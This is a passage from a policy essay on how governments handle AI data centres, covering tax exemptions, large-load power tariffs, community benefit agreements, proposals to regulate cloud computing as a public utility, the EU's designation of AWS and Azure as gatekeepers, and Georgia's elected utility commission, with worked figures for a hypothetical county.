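The industry's defenders reject the word "subsidy". National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, for good reason, and that data centres receive the same treatment. This is a fair point, since economists generally think sales taxes should fall on what households buy and not on a company's tools. It fits Virginia's exemption less well. A data centre there normally has to invest $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs to qualify, so a small firm buying its own servers usually pays the tax. The argument also does not cover a property tax abatement that a county negotiates with one company.

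Other taxes may make up some of the loss. *Can Wisconsin Recoup Billions In Data Center Tax Breaks?* (Schulz, 2026) describes an analysis that finds income, utility and property taxes could offset the sales tax that Wisconsin forgoes. But the state's fiscal bureau expects four planned projects to cost $1.5 billion in sales tax during construction and $269 million a year afterward. Like Virginia's counties, Wisconsin's local governments could gain from property taxes while the state budget bears the cost.

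Governors have begun to act before there is agreement on the numbers. Ohio's Mike DeWine suspended the state's tax break in May 2026 (Levy, 2026), and Thomson Reuters lists pauses in Nebraska, Illinois and Massachusetts. Ohio's pause applies only to new applicants. Its largest existing agreements give Amazon, Google and Meta decades of exemptions, and Ohio localities usually add a 75 per cent property tax abatement for 15 to 30 years, according to Signal Ohio. The invented county could avoid being locked in by ending its abatement after ten years or once it has forgone $700 million, whichever comes first. At $140 million a year, it would reach the $700 million limit after five years. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 per cent of voters chose to require a public vote before the city offers a data center developer any tax incentive.

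### The power deal

To serve the campus, the invented county's utility spends $3 billion on a power plant, lines and substations. It plans to recover the money over 30 years, or $100 million a year before investors' returns. If the utility charges only for each unit of power used, the campus covers this cost when it uses all the power it has contracted for. If it uses only half, it pays half, and the utility's other customers pay the rest. A minimum charge makes the company pay for most of its contracted power even if it uses less.

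| Share of contracted power that the campus uses | Other customers pay, with no minimum | Other customers pay, with an 85% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 50% | $50 million a year ($100 each) | $15 million a year ($30 each) |
| None | $100 million a year ($200 each) | $15 million a year ($30 each) |

The minimum charge applies only until the contract ends. If the contract lasts 15 years and the company then leaves, the utility has recovered only half of its $3 billion. The other $1.5 billion is a stranded cost, meaning money spent on equipment that the intended user no longer pays for. Shared among 500,000 customers, it comes to $3,000 each. A new occupant who needed half the power would cut this to $1,500.

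Companies are unlikely to sign a 30-year contract, since JLARC found that they usually plan a data centre's costs over 15 to 20 years. The utility could instead recover the $3 billion over a 15-year contract, which would double the campus's yearly charge to $200 million but leave no costs unrecovered when the contract ends. Or it could spread the recovery over 30 years and charge an exit fee equal to whatever it has not yet recovered, which would be $2 billion if the company leaves after ten years and $1.5 billion after fifteen. The fee would be worth little if only a shell company with no other assets owed it, so the utility would need a guarantee from the parent company or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the customer does not.

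Utilities reply that large customers can lower everyone's rates by sharing the large costs of a power system that hardly change with use. If the campus paid $160 million a year at full use, it would cover its own $100 million cost and contribute $60 million to the lines and plants that other customers now fund alone. Their bills would fall by $120 a year on average. If the campus used half its power and paid only for what it used, it would pay $80 million, and other bills would rise by $40. With an 85 per cent minimum charge, it would pay $136 million, and other bills would fall by $72. On these numbers, other customers gain whenever the campus pays for more than 62.5 per cent of its contracted power, so the utilities' claim depends on the minimum charge that some large customers resist.

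JLARC notes that new large customers, such as factories, had not usually raised other customers' costs, because they arrived gradually and the system had room for them. Its consultant also found in 2024 that data centres served by three Virginia utilities were paying the full cost of their service. But meeting even half of the demand that JLARC forecasts would require 80 to 90 per cent more generating capacity by 2040. As a result, a typical household served by Dominion, the state's largest utility, could pay $14 to $37 more a month by then, before inflation.

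### Large-load tariffs in Ohio, Florida and Ireland

Many utilities now write such protections into a large-load tariff, a set of special terms for very large customers that is meant to keep their costs off other bills. The best known is that of AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area. As JLARC described the utility's proposal, any data centre above 25 MW would pay for at least 85 per cent of the energy it expected to need, for at least 12 years. Ohio's utility commission approved a version in July 2025. Its minimum charge applies for up to 12 years, including a four-year period in which the customer builds up to its full load. The customer must also prove that it can pay, and it owes an exit fee if it cancels the project. Developers' requests for power then fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW, which suggests that many had been speculative. Discouraging such requests may be the tariff's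 greatest benefit, because a utility that plans for customers who never arrive can be left with stranded costs even if no existing customer leaves.

Copying AEP Ohio's terms would not be enough for the invented county. AEP Ohio owns power lines but no power plants, so its minimum charge covers much less than the invented utility's would need to cover. After 12 years, the invented utility would still have $1.8 billion to recover, or $3,600 per customer.

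Florida's SB 484, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed in 2026, requires the state's Public Service Commission to ensure that data centres pay for their own utilities without shifting the cost to consumers, but leaves the method to the commission. Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* reports that DeSantis had wanted a stricter bill, and that the law lets companies keep their plans confidential for a year. A state study of data centres is due by July 2027. Florida households cannot tell how much protection they have until the commission sets the contract length, minimum charge and exit fee.

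Ireland shifts the risk differently, by making the company supply power as well as use it. Marciniak presents the policy as the regulator's response to the strain that fast-growing demand had put on the grid. Under rules adopted in December 2025, a large new data centre must provide generation or storage, on its site or nearby, to match the capacity it requests. After a transition period, it must also match at least 80 per cent of its yearly use with new renewable power generated in Ireland. Under such rules, the company in the invented county would pay for the power plant and be left with it if demand fell. The utility would pay only for lines and substations, not the full $3 billion. But the county might have to accept a gas plant, and it would have less leverage over a company with its own power supply.

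None of these rules protects other customers completely, because costs can reach their bills by less visible routes. For *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School reviewed nearly 50 regulatory cases and were sceptical of utilities' assurances. They describe special contracts whose prices outsiders cannot check, regional transmission costs that states divide among customers using formulas written before such large loads existed, and data centres that connect directly to a power plant and avoid paying for the wider grid. They argue that utilities have an incentive to shift costs because they compete for data centres, earn more when they build more, and can fund discounts from other customers' bills. This account is hard to reconcile with JLARC's finding that data centres paid their way, but JLARC's consultant studied only three utilities,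 and mostly their standard rates. The Harvard review gives clearer evidence of how costs could shift than of how much has shifted.

A customer can also leave a utility without closing its building. Virginia lets customers above 90 MW buy their power from another supplier, which JLARC calls retail choice. Dominion estimated that if every eligible customer did so, more than $600 million a year in costs would shift to the remaining customers, or about $150 for a typical household. JLARC suggests exit fees or charges that follow the customer to its new supplier.

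Small utilities could get into financial trouble faster if a data centre doesn't pay. One customer-owned cooperative in Virginia estimated that the data centres it expects would run up power bills of $20 million to $40 million a week. A winter storm could push one week's bill above $100 million. The cooperative must pay its supplier weekly even if a data centre disputes its bill. Some cooperatives therefore ask for deposits and weekly payment, but others told JLARC that the largest customers resist putting up that much collateral.

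No tariff stops a shortage from raising the market price of power for everyone. JLARC notes that electricity bills in Virginia could rise even if the industry built elsewhere in the same regional market.

### What developers promise to local governments

Some promises don't fit in a tax bill or an electricity tariff, so governments put them in a community benefit agreement, a contract in which a developer makes enforceable promises to local people or their government. Unlike a zoning ordinance, which applies to every developer and goes through public comment, the contract covers one project and can require things that an ordinance cannot, such as money for a fire station.

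The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten such contracts between developers and local governments. Most have other names, such as "development agreement", and the federation needed public records requests to get some of them, as its *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* explains. Nine of the ten deal with taxes and eight with financial contributions, while only five mention noise and two mention electronic waste.

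Developers' payments to communities often look larger than they are because tax breaks offset them. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the developer will pay $18 million into a community fund, and the city will rebate an estimated $529 million of property tax over 20 years, so the fund returns about three cents of each dollar rebated. In Festus, Missouri, the $40 million in community payments depends on an abatement that starts at 100 per cent of the tax on equipment. El Paso, Texas, offers incentives worth up to $550 million over 35 years and asks for 50 jobs. If the company received the full amount and created only those 50 jobs, each would cost about $314,000 a year. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated $20 million for a foundation and a clean energy fund in a contract with no tax break.

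How firm a promise is depends on its wording, and the same contract can be firm on one subject and vague on the next.

| Subject | Wording that a court could apply | Wording that leaves little to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Lancaster: no more than 20,000 gallons a day | Festus: a water plan to follow later |
| Noise | Frederick County, Maryland: 55 decibels at the boundary | Lancaster: no decibel limit |
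| Money | Lancaster: $20 million, backed by a letter of credit | Pima County: projected sums, paid at the developer's sole discretion |
| Jobs | Warrenton, Missouri: 35 per phase, averaging $100,000 in pay | Marysville, Ohio: about 50, as a good-faith estimate |
| Roads | Festus: the developer pays | Marysville: the parties cooperate in a "commercially reasonable manner" |

### Who can sue and what they can win

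As a rule, only the parties to a contract can sue over it, unless the contract gives rights to somebody else. In older community benefit agreements, such as the 2001 deal over the development beside the Staples Center arena in Los Angeles, neighbourhood groups signed the contract themselves and could enforce it. The data centre contracts are mostly between a developer and a local government. A resident kept awake by the campus therefore has to persuade the council to act, and the council may be reluctant if the campus provides 23 per cent of its revenue. Lancaster's contract makes enforcement harder still, because noise testing happens only if the city complains, which it may do only once every two years. The invented county could name neighbourhood associations as beneficiaries with the right to sue, and require the company to pay their legal costs when they win.

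The value of a right to sue depends on what the court can award. Pima County's agreement over Project Blue requires air cooling, but it bars the county from seeking specific performance (a court order to keep a promise) or damages for indirect losses. If the developer switched to water cooling, the county could claim only its direct financial loss, which might be close to nothing. Disputes over renewable energy go to nonbinding mediation. DeKalb, Illinois, by contrast, kept the right to specific performance.

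Most of the contracts also give a company time to correct a breach, from 15 days in DeKalb to 90 in Marysville. That is reasonable for a late report but not for a broken water limit. A campus that overused water for four weeks every August could stop within a 60-day correction period each year and never be in default. The invented county's contract should allow one correction in any three years and treat any further breach in that time as an immediate default.

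Proving the size of a loss is difficult, so some contracts use liquidated damages, a sum the parties fix in advance. The St. Louis terms set such payments for hiring too few people and for producing less tax than projected. American courts will usually enforce a sum that reasonably estimates the harm but refuse one that merely punishes. In the invented county, using recycled water would cost the company $15 million a year, so it would save money by breaking its promise and paying any smaller sum. But if the county can show only $3 million of harm, a court might strike down a payment large enough to change the company's mind.

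A local government can avoid this problem by controlling a benefit that the company wants. El Paso cuts its tax grants if the developer misses the jobs target, and Warrenton's developer must make larger payments in place of tax. Neither city has to prove a loss or win a lawsuit first. The invented county could make each year's $140 million abatement depend on an independent engineer certifying the water, noise and jobs figures. Missing one target might cost the company a fifth of the abatement, or $28 million, almost twice what it would save by breaking the water promise. A county that grants no abatement can use a deposit in the same way, but it will have less money to withhold.

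Clawbacks, which make a company repay past tax breaks, are usually weaker than they sound. Marysville exempts new buildings from tax for 15 years. If the data centre shuts down for more than a year, the city can recover up to all the exempted tax for that year and the two before it, with a claim on the property as security. On the same terms, the invented county would recover at most $420 million of the $1.4 billion it had forgone if the campus closed after ten years.

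These penalties are also largely untested. Several officials and advocates told the Federation of American Scientists that they knew of no data centre that had ever closed or gone through formal decommissioning. One advised others to approve a dismantling plan when they approve the site. The invented county could require a deposit before construction to cover dismantling, because by the time a campus closes its owner may have no money or may be a different company.

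A change of owner can undo a careful contract. Marysville's developer can transfer its agreement to an affiliate or a buyer without asking the city, and can end its own liability by giving notice. Frederick County must approve any transfer, and the obligations bind every later owner of the land. Lenders with a claim on the property must also accept that the county's agreement comes first. Otherwise, if the company failed, a bank that seized the campus might be able to sell it free of those obligations.

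In return for more than $110 million in contributions, Frederick agreed to freeze its zoning rules during construction. Under the contract, any later county rule that reduces what the developer may build automatically counts as a breach. DeKalb agreed that its future ordinances would not apply to the project unless the developer chose to accept them. A company about to spend $20 billion can reasonably ask for protection against a county changing its mind, but these clauses also bind councils that voters have not yet elected. If the invented county's residents replaced the council over noise, a stricter limit passed by the new members could put the county in breach. Its contract could instead freeze the size and location of the eight buildings and expressly leave the county free to tighten its rules on noise, water and generator emissions.

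## Regulating AI infrastructure as a public utility

A development contract covers one campus, and a weak clause in it can bind a county for decades. Public utility regulation sets general rules instead. The company stays privately owned, but it must serve the public on fair terms, and a public body approves its prices and can revise them as conditions change. The invented county's electricity supplier already works this way. Several American lawyers and campaigners want similar rules for companies that rent out computing power.

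### From grain elevators to electric power

In the 1870s much of the Midwest's grain passed through Chicago, where railways unloaded it into tall warehouses called elevators. Nine firms controlled the city's fourteen elevators and agreed on prices each year. Illinois capped the charges. Ira Munn and George Scott, who ran an elevator, refused to comply and took their case to the US Supreme Court, which ruled against them in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that owners who devote property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of that use. He wrote that the elevators stood in the "gateway of commerce", a phrase he took from the owners' lawyers, and could take a toll from everyone who passed.

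Justice Stephen Field objected that this put nearly every business at the mercy of the legislature. The Court later came close to accepting that result. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), a case about the price of milk, it held that there is no closed list of businesses whose prices a state may control. A legislature regulating cloud computing would therefore need a reasonable public purpose, but it would not have to show that the service resembles grain storage. It also could not set prices so low that they amounted to taking the company's property.

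Utility regulation grew to have five main parts, which would transfer to computing with varying ease.

| Part | For an electric utility | For a company that rents out computing |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve | It connects any customer in its territory who pays | It accepts any lawful customer, including its competitors |
| Equal treatment | Similar customers pay the same published rate | Similar customers get the same discounts and the same place in the queue for chips |
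| Approved prices | It justifies its costs before a commission | It justifies the price of an hour on one chip |
| Separation of business lines | In some states, the owner of the wires cannot own power plants | The owner of the data centres cannot also sell AI models |
| Supervision | It files standard accounts and reports blackouts | It files standard accounts and reports outages |

The railways show why equal treatment matters. Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025), in *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, recall that railways secretly gave Standard Oil rebates of up to 50 per cent while farmers paid the full rate. Regulators largely ended such deals by making railways publish their rates and keep standard accounts. Nie and colleagues compare those rebates to cloud providers' discounts for big spenders and their largely unpublished deals with AI companies. Some discounts are fair, since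 a customer who commits to three years of use, for example, lowers the provider's risk. Electricity regulators allow a utility to charge customers different rates when it can show that the differences reflect its costs.

The duty to serve is harder to transfer from electricity to AI infrastructure, because electricity commissions rarely have to consider what customers publish. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler because it judged Parler unable to find and remove posts that incited violence. Nie and colleagues think private companies should not make such decisions alone. Under a duty to serve, Amazon would have had to keep Parler as a customer unless a published rule allowed a refusal, and a public body would have had to write that rule.

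### The price of an hour's computing

A commission sets prices by first working out how much money the company needs in a year:

Revenue requirement = operating cost + depreciation + tax + (rate of return × asset base)

Operating cost includes staff and electricity. Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over the years the company expects to use it. The asset base is the money investors have put in and not yet recovered, and the return on it pays interest to lenders and profit to shareholders. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the Supreme Court said that shareholders' returns should match those of businesses with similar risks.

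Suppose a compute utility has $2 billion of assets, an allowed return of 9 per cent, operating costs of $250 million and a tax bill of $20 million. It has 50,000 accelerators (specialised AI chips), which customers rent 70 per cent of the time, so it sells 306.6 million accelerator-hours a year.

| First-year costs | Equipment lasts five years | Equipment lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | $250 million | $250 million |
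| Depreciation | $400 million | $667 million |
| Tax | $20 million | $20 million |
| Return | $180 million | $180 million |
| Revenue requirement | $850 million | $1,117 million |
| Price per accelerator-hour | $2.77 | $3.64 |

Assuming that the equipment will be useful for three years instead of five raises the price to customers by 87 cents an hour, or 31 per cent. Lawyers in electricity cases spend much of their time on the rate of return, but here a whole percentage point of return would add only $20 million, or about 7 cents an hour. The return would have to rise from 9 per cent to over 22 per cent to add 87 cents.

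A power plant's depreciation is much less sensitive to its assumed lifespan. If a $2 billion plant lasts 30 years instead of 40, its yearly depreciation rises from $50 million to $67 million. Nobody knows the right lifespan to assume for accelerators, and the companies that own the most of them disagree. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

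If the commission assumes the chips will last five years and customers abandon them after three, investors or the remaining customers must cover the unrecovered $800 million. If it assumes three years and the chips last five, customers in the first three years will have paid for the chips in full. Customers in the fourth and fifth years would owe only operating costs and tax, or 88 cents an hour.

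Competition makes the problem worse. Under the five-year assumption, the regulated price falls slowly as the asset base shrinks, reaching $2.54 in the third year. Rivals that also started at $2.77 but cut their prices by a quarter each year would by then charge $1.56, and customers who could switch to them would. If half the customers left and the utility's costs stayed the same, the rest would have to pay about $5 an hour. Electric utilities mostly avoid this because their customers have no other supplier. Cost-based prices therefore suit computing only where customers can't easily switch, and those are also the customers who most need protection.

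A commission could instead apply the formula only to the parts that age slowly. Suppose that $600 million of the $2 billion went on buildings and power equipment with a 20-year life. Depreciation and return on these assets would total $84 million a year, and would rise by only $10 million a year if their expected life were cut to 15 years. The owner would have to rent space and power to anyone at the approved price, and the tenants would compete on the chips they installed.

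### Proposals for cloud and AI

The main American proposals focus on equal treatment, separation and supervision rather than cost-based prices. The broadest is *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2023). It combines utility law with industrial policy, publicly provided alternatives ("public options") and cooperative governance, and aims to help competition and reduce inequality. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, from the LPE Project, divides the supply chain into chips, cloud infrastructure, models and applications, so a government can use a different tool at each layer. For instance, utility law might suit the cloud, while a subsidy might do more for chip-making.

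More detailed plans for the cloud differ in who would regulate and how far they would go.

| | Open Markets Institute | Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A dedicated body | Federal legislation | State utility commissions, at least to begin with |
| Terms for customers | Fair, open and the same for all comers | Reasonable and equal, without volume-commitment discounts or fees for moving data out | Published prices, no discrimination |
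| Selling off cloud businesses | Yes | Yes | Not proposed |
| Switching provider | Portable data, compatible systems | Free and timely transfers, compatible systems | Compatible systems |
| Security and resilience | Audits and stress tests | Identity checks on customers, limits on foreign ownership, critical infrastructure status | Not proposed |

*Engineering the Cloud Commons* (2025), by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, treats the cloud as a single system whose failure could stop hospitals and banks, which explains the stress tests. The institute also wants public money to supplement private providers, but not replace them. Its recommendations on the EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act include a single marketplace where buyers could compare computing prices. Rivals would set the prices and the regulator would make them visible, which avoids having to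 guess how long a chip will last.

Asad Ramzanali's plan for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*, gives most weight to competition and national security. It explains how a customer gets stuck with one provider. A start-up receives free credits from Amazon's cloud, builds its product with Amazon's own tools and stores its data there. It later wants AI models that Amazon's service doesn't offer, but moving its data out carries a fee, although moving it in was free. According to Ramzanali, the Federal Trade Commission also found that large providers gave companies they had invested in priority over smaller start-ups for scarce chips.

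A neutrality rule would forbid that favouritism, but the regulator would have to prove each case from the provider's own records. Forcing the company to sell its cloud business removes the motive, but it is a far larger step. Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) notes that Amazon Web Services (AWS) earns 66 per cent of Amazon's profits. Ramzanali answers that some investors expect the separated businesses to be worth more. If so, shareholders could already demand the split, and since they haven't, at least some probably value the combination. Ramzanali intends each of the six policies to work alone, so Congress could adopt the policy on portable data and leave the sale for later.

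Congress has a clearer legal path than the states to regulating cloud providers. A state commission that set terms for one would be regulating a service also sold in every other state, and courts might strike down its rules as they did the states' limits on interstate railway rates in the 1880s. A state could more safely begin by setting terms in the cloud contracts of its own agencies and counties. Ramzanali acknowledges, however, that courts have also struck down federal neutrality rules for broadband providers.

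These plans would help the invented county mainly as a customer. Its payroll, emergency dispatch and billing run on the hyperscaler's cloud, and free data transfers would reduce the cost of leaving. The plans would do little for the campus's neighbours, who buy nothing from it. Open Markets' proposal for full environmental reporting comes closest to addressing their concerns.

### What rules on price and access leave out

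Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks the public utility model has a built-in gap. Her *Public Utility for What?* (2026) finds that lawyers use "public utility" to mean a type of resource, a type of regulation, or the whole business of getting infrastructure built for the public's benefit. In all three senses, the usual tools govern who gets the service and on what terms, but leave companies to choose what goes into the system and how to design it.

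Cohen's example is an electricity grid. A commission can make the grid serve everybody at an approved price whether its power comes from coal or wind. The United States has controlled pollution from power plants mainly through separate laws such as the Clean Air Act. When governments later wanted cleaner grids, the companies protected by the old arrangements were among the loudest opponents.

For AI, the argument concerns the data companies use to train models. Platforms give app developers free software kits for tasks such as maps or logins, and use those kits to collect data about the apps' users. Cohen argues that datasets gathered this way favour particular kinds of content, and that this gives the models trained on them faults such as confident falsehoods and antisocial replies. A rule that gave every developer equal access to the same datasets would spread those faults more evenly.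 Similarly, renting out computing on equal terms could leave more companies dependent on a few enormous data centres, because some chip designs only work well in very large groups.

Cohen accepts that wider access to computing is a good idea, so the article is a case for adding to utility regulation rather than replacing it. Its weakest point is its firmest prediction, that more powerful models trained on more data will almost certainly have worse versions of both faults. Developers can correct a model's behaviour after its initial training, so poor data need not lead to poor replies. The general distinction between access and design holds up without that prediction. A campus's location, fuel and cooling are matters of design, and a rule about who may rent its chips, and at what price, doesn't settle them.

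### The economists' objections

Critics of utility regulation reply that price controls are meant for monopolies. Cloud customers can choose among three large companies and several smaller ones, and Google has been gaining on Amazon. Reason's *Will Antitrust Policy Smother the Power of AI?* adds that AI makes it easier to build rival digital services, and it favours enforcing existing laws after harm occurs over imposing heavy rules beforehand. The argument about rival services is good for apps and websites but weaker for data centres, since a company that uses AI to write a competing search engine still has to rent the computers that run it. Having several providers also doesn't help a customer who has already built everything on one of them.

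Another objection is that regulated companies would invest less, or build more slowly. A new data centre may fail, and investors accept that risk because it may also earn far more than expected. If a commission caps the gains but leaves investors with the losses, the project becomes less attractive. *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*, a 1962 paper by the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, describes the opposite danger. If a company's allowed return is higher than what it pays for capital, the company gains from every extra dollar it adds to its asset base, and so has a reason to build too much.

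Both dangers arise when the allowed return differs from the return investors require. If investors in the hypothetical compute utility demand 12 per cent, a 9 per cent return on $2 billion leaves them $60 million a year short, and they will put their money elsewhere. If they would accept 7 per cent, the company earns an extra $40 million a year and wants a larger asset base. The commission has to guess what investors require in an industry with little history, and it will probably set the return too high or too low.

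The bias also affects how the company does its work. Suppose it can raise output by the same amount with either $100 million of extra accelerators or $20 million a year of software engineering. Over five years, customers would pay $127 million for the accelerators, including the 9 per cent return, and $100 million for the engineers. If the company's cost of capital is 7 per cent, shareholders would make about $6 million from the accelerators, after that cost, and nothing from the engineers. Economists have found mixed evidence of this effect in electric utilities, partly because commissions can refuse to pay for wasteful spending and utilities keep any savings they make between rate cases.

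In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a pattern now known as regulatory capture. This happens because a regulated company has far more at stake than any one customer. If the invented county's electric utility has $5 billion of assets, one more percentage point of return is worth $50 million a year to its shareholders, who can easily justify spending a few million on lawyers and experts. The same point costs each of the 500,000 customers $100 a year, and few of them will sit through weeks of testimony to save that much.

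A regulator can be captured without bribery, or even sympathy for the company. The most important figure in setting a compute utility's price is the working life of its chips, and the company knows far more about that than the commission's staff. A regulator who has to rely on the company's estimate will often reach a conclusion close to the company's.

### Europe's gatekeeper rules

The European Union has adopted a lighter form of supervision that does not set prices. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that stand between businesses and their customers much as Chicago's grain elevators did. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon and Microsoft as the first cloud gatekeepers, for AWS and Azure (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*).

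The test for designation under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is normally numerical. According to Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, a company must have a yearly turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion, along with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business customers in the EU, and must have held its position for three years. AWS and Azure fell short. They sell mostly through contracts with organisations, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission can also investigate and designate a company that has a significant effect on the EU market, serves as an important gateway and holds a lasting position.

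After a year's investigation, the Commission found that AWS and Azure are the EU's two largest cloud providers and have led the market for nearly two decades. Businesses in travel, healthcare, finance and retail depend on them to reach customers. Proprietary technical features make it hard for these businesses to leave, and the two companies' heavy investment in AI strengthens their position. These findings concern dependence more than size, and a region should want to know about its own dependence too.

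Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, until early June 2027. They must let users switch between the software services available through their clouds, and give users continuous, real-time access to their own data so that they can move it. Kirkwood reports that breaches can bring fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission will continue what it calls a dialogue with the companies about compliance. According to *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026), Amazon plans to challenge its designation in court, and Microsoft complains that the Commission left out Google.

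Kirkwood notes that few of the act's other duties suit cloud services, because lawmakers wrote it with consumer platforms in mind. A separate investigation into whether the act can deal with unfair practices in the cloud is still open. The Open Markets Institute's *Taming the Hyperscalers* recommends that the EU amend the act, require access on fair terms, set up a central supervisor and move towards separating the cloud businesses from their parent companies.

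Of the five parts of utility regulation, the new duties cover supervision and some of equal treatment. They don't make a provider accept every customer, justify its prices or sell anything. They also barely address reliability. A Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing in several countries. Portable data would not have kept those services running unless they already had a second provider.

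Suppose the invented county were in Europe. Changing its cloud provider would cost $8 million, with perhaps $2 million going to moving data and paying two providers at once, and $6 million to rewriting software that uses the provider's proprietary features. The portability duty would reduce only the $2 million. The Commission's finding about proprietary features suggests that the cost of rewriting software is the main obstacle, and that cost will fall only if the duty to allow switching between software services covers those features.

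### Georgia's utility commission

In *Munn*, Waite told people who feared that legislatures would abuse their power over prices to go to the polls rather than the courts. Georgia is one of the few states where voters elect their utility regulators. The five members of its Public Service Commission serve six-year terms and approve the rates of Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility. Each member must live in a particular district, but the whole state votes on every seat.

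For three years Georgians could not use that vote. *‘It’s a mess’: Georgia utility elections restart amid power price hikes* (Niesse, 2025) describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs argued that statewide voting discriminates against Black voters. A federal judge agreed in 2022, an appeals court reversed the ruling the next year, and the state held no commission elections until 2025. Three of the five members, all Republicans, stayed on after their terms expired. *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026) reports that the commission meanwhile approved six rate increases, which added $43 a month to the average household's bill. Stigler's theory assumes that each customer loses too little to care, but many Georgians cared about paying an extra $516 a year.

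In November 2025 two Democrats, Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson, unseated the Republicans Fitz Johnson and Tim Echols on the Georgia Public Service Commission. On 19 December, before the winners took office in January, the defeated members joined a 5–0 vote that let Georgia Power add 9,885 megawatts of capacity, mostly for data centres. Guards escorted protesters from the room, according to WABE's *Commissioners approve Georgia Power expansion despite questions, protests* (2025). The law firm Perkins Coie's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power's Major Generation Expansion* puts construction at $16.5 billion and the eventual cost to customers at $50 billion to $60 billion. Under the revenue formula, a 9 per cent return over 40 years would account for about $30 billion of the difference, before any operating cost or tax.

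It is unclear whether this was regulatory capture, despite the timing. The commission's staff had worried that data centre companies hadn't signed contracts for all the power and that the new plants might become stranded assets. Staff then negotiated a backstop, described in the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025), under which Georgia Power covers any shortfall from 2029 to 2031. Large customers may also have to make minimum payments for 15 years. A fully captured regulator probably would not have sought such terms. But the backstop covers only three years of the plants' decades-long lives, so for most of that time households depend on contracts with companies that may leave.

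The promised benefit is also difficult to check. Georgia Power says the deal will put $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical bill from 2028. The $8.50 would come off whatever increase the company then requests, and the company chooses how much to request.

Voters completed the commission's change of control on 3 November 2026 by re-electing Hubbard and choosing another Democrat, Shelia Edwards, for an open seat. Outside groups spent more than $5 million on the two races, including over $3 million from pro-industry groups supporting Edwards's Republican opponent. Climate groups raised more than $2 million for Democratic candidates. From January 2027 Democrats will hold three of the five seats, their first majority in at least 20 years. In Bovens's terms, voters were a forum that could impose consequences on the commission's members, and they did so twice.

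That forum had poor information. In August 2026 Georgia Power announced an agreement to supply an OpenAI data centre in Savannah that is expected to need 3,200 megawatts, more than the invented utility's entire peak demand with its campus running. The company said the deal would be worth $15 a month to a typical household but would not discuss the details. *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait* (Sanders, 2026) describes the public copy of the contract as heavily redacted, and Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator for the first time* (2026) describes it as entirely redacted. Voters could punish the commission for high bills but could not judge whether this contract would raise or lower them.

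The election also came too late for some decisions. Hubbard, who calls the Republican commission a "rubber stamp" for Georgia Power, told 95.5 WSB (*New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC could bring changes to utility bills*, 2026) that the new members "can't un-ring the bell" of Plant Vogtle, a very expensive nuclear station whose cost is already in customers' bills. The December 2025 expansion may be easier to reopen. The commission said then it would have ample time to change or reverse its approval if the data centre contracts did not appear, but Isabella Ariza, a lawyer for the Sierra Club, an environmental group, expected approval to make it harder to keep any of the cost out of bills later.

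Hubbard plans to begin with hearings on why bills are high and wants data centres to pay the full additional cost of serving them. Households may not see much difference soon, partly because base rates are frozen until the end of 2028.

Georgia Power's parent, Southern Company, will have more to gain from the commission's decisions than before. Swartz (2026), in *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings*, reports that Southern's third-quarter profits rose to $2 billion from $1.7 billion a year earlier, and that its five-year building plan totals $85 billion. Its utilities in Georgia and Alabama are asking for bids to supply more power. If they build the plants themselves, the plan could reach $100 billion. Averch and Johnson's theory predicts that they would rather build, because a utility earns a return on plants it owns and usually none on power it buys. The new commission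 can test this by comparing the outside bids with the utility's own, and it can publish its reasons if the utility wins at a higher price.

Other signs of capture take longer to interpret. Tricia Pridemore, the Republican who gave up the seat that Edwards won, voted for the expansion, ran unsuccessfully for Congress and now works for a company that builds data centres. Her new job doesn't show that she voted with it in mind, but a waiting period before commissioners could join companies that benefit from their decisions would prevent that doubt. The new majority also needs watching. If it approves solar projects that cost more than the alternatives, voters should ask about the climate groups' $2 million just as they asked about the industry's $3 million.

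The invented county's residents could do what Georgia's voters did only if their state elects its commissioners. If the governor appoints them, voters angry about power bills would have to weigh those bills against their other reasons for keeping the governor.

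## Putting AI infrastructure in public ownership

Georgia's voters could replace the people who regulate their electric company, but the company still belongs to its shareholders, who choose its managers and keep its profits. Public ownership would give that control and those profits to the public. Public compute is computing capacity that a government owns or funds and allocates by public rules. Its consequences depend on whether the government owns the machines or pays for time on someone else's.

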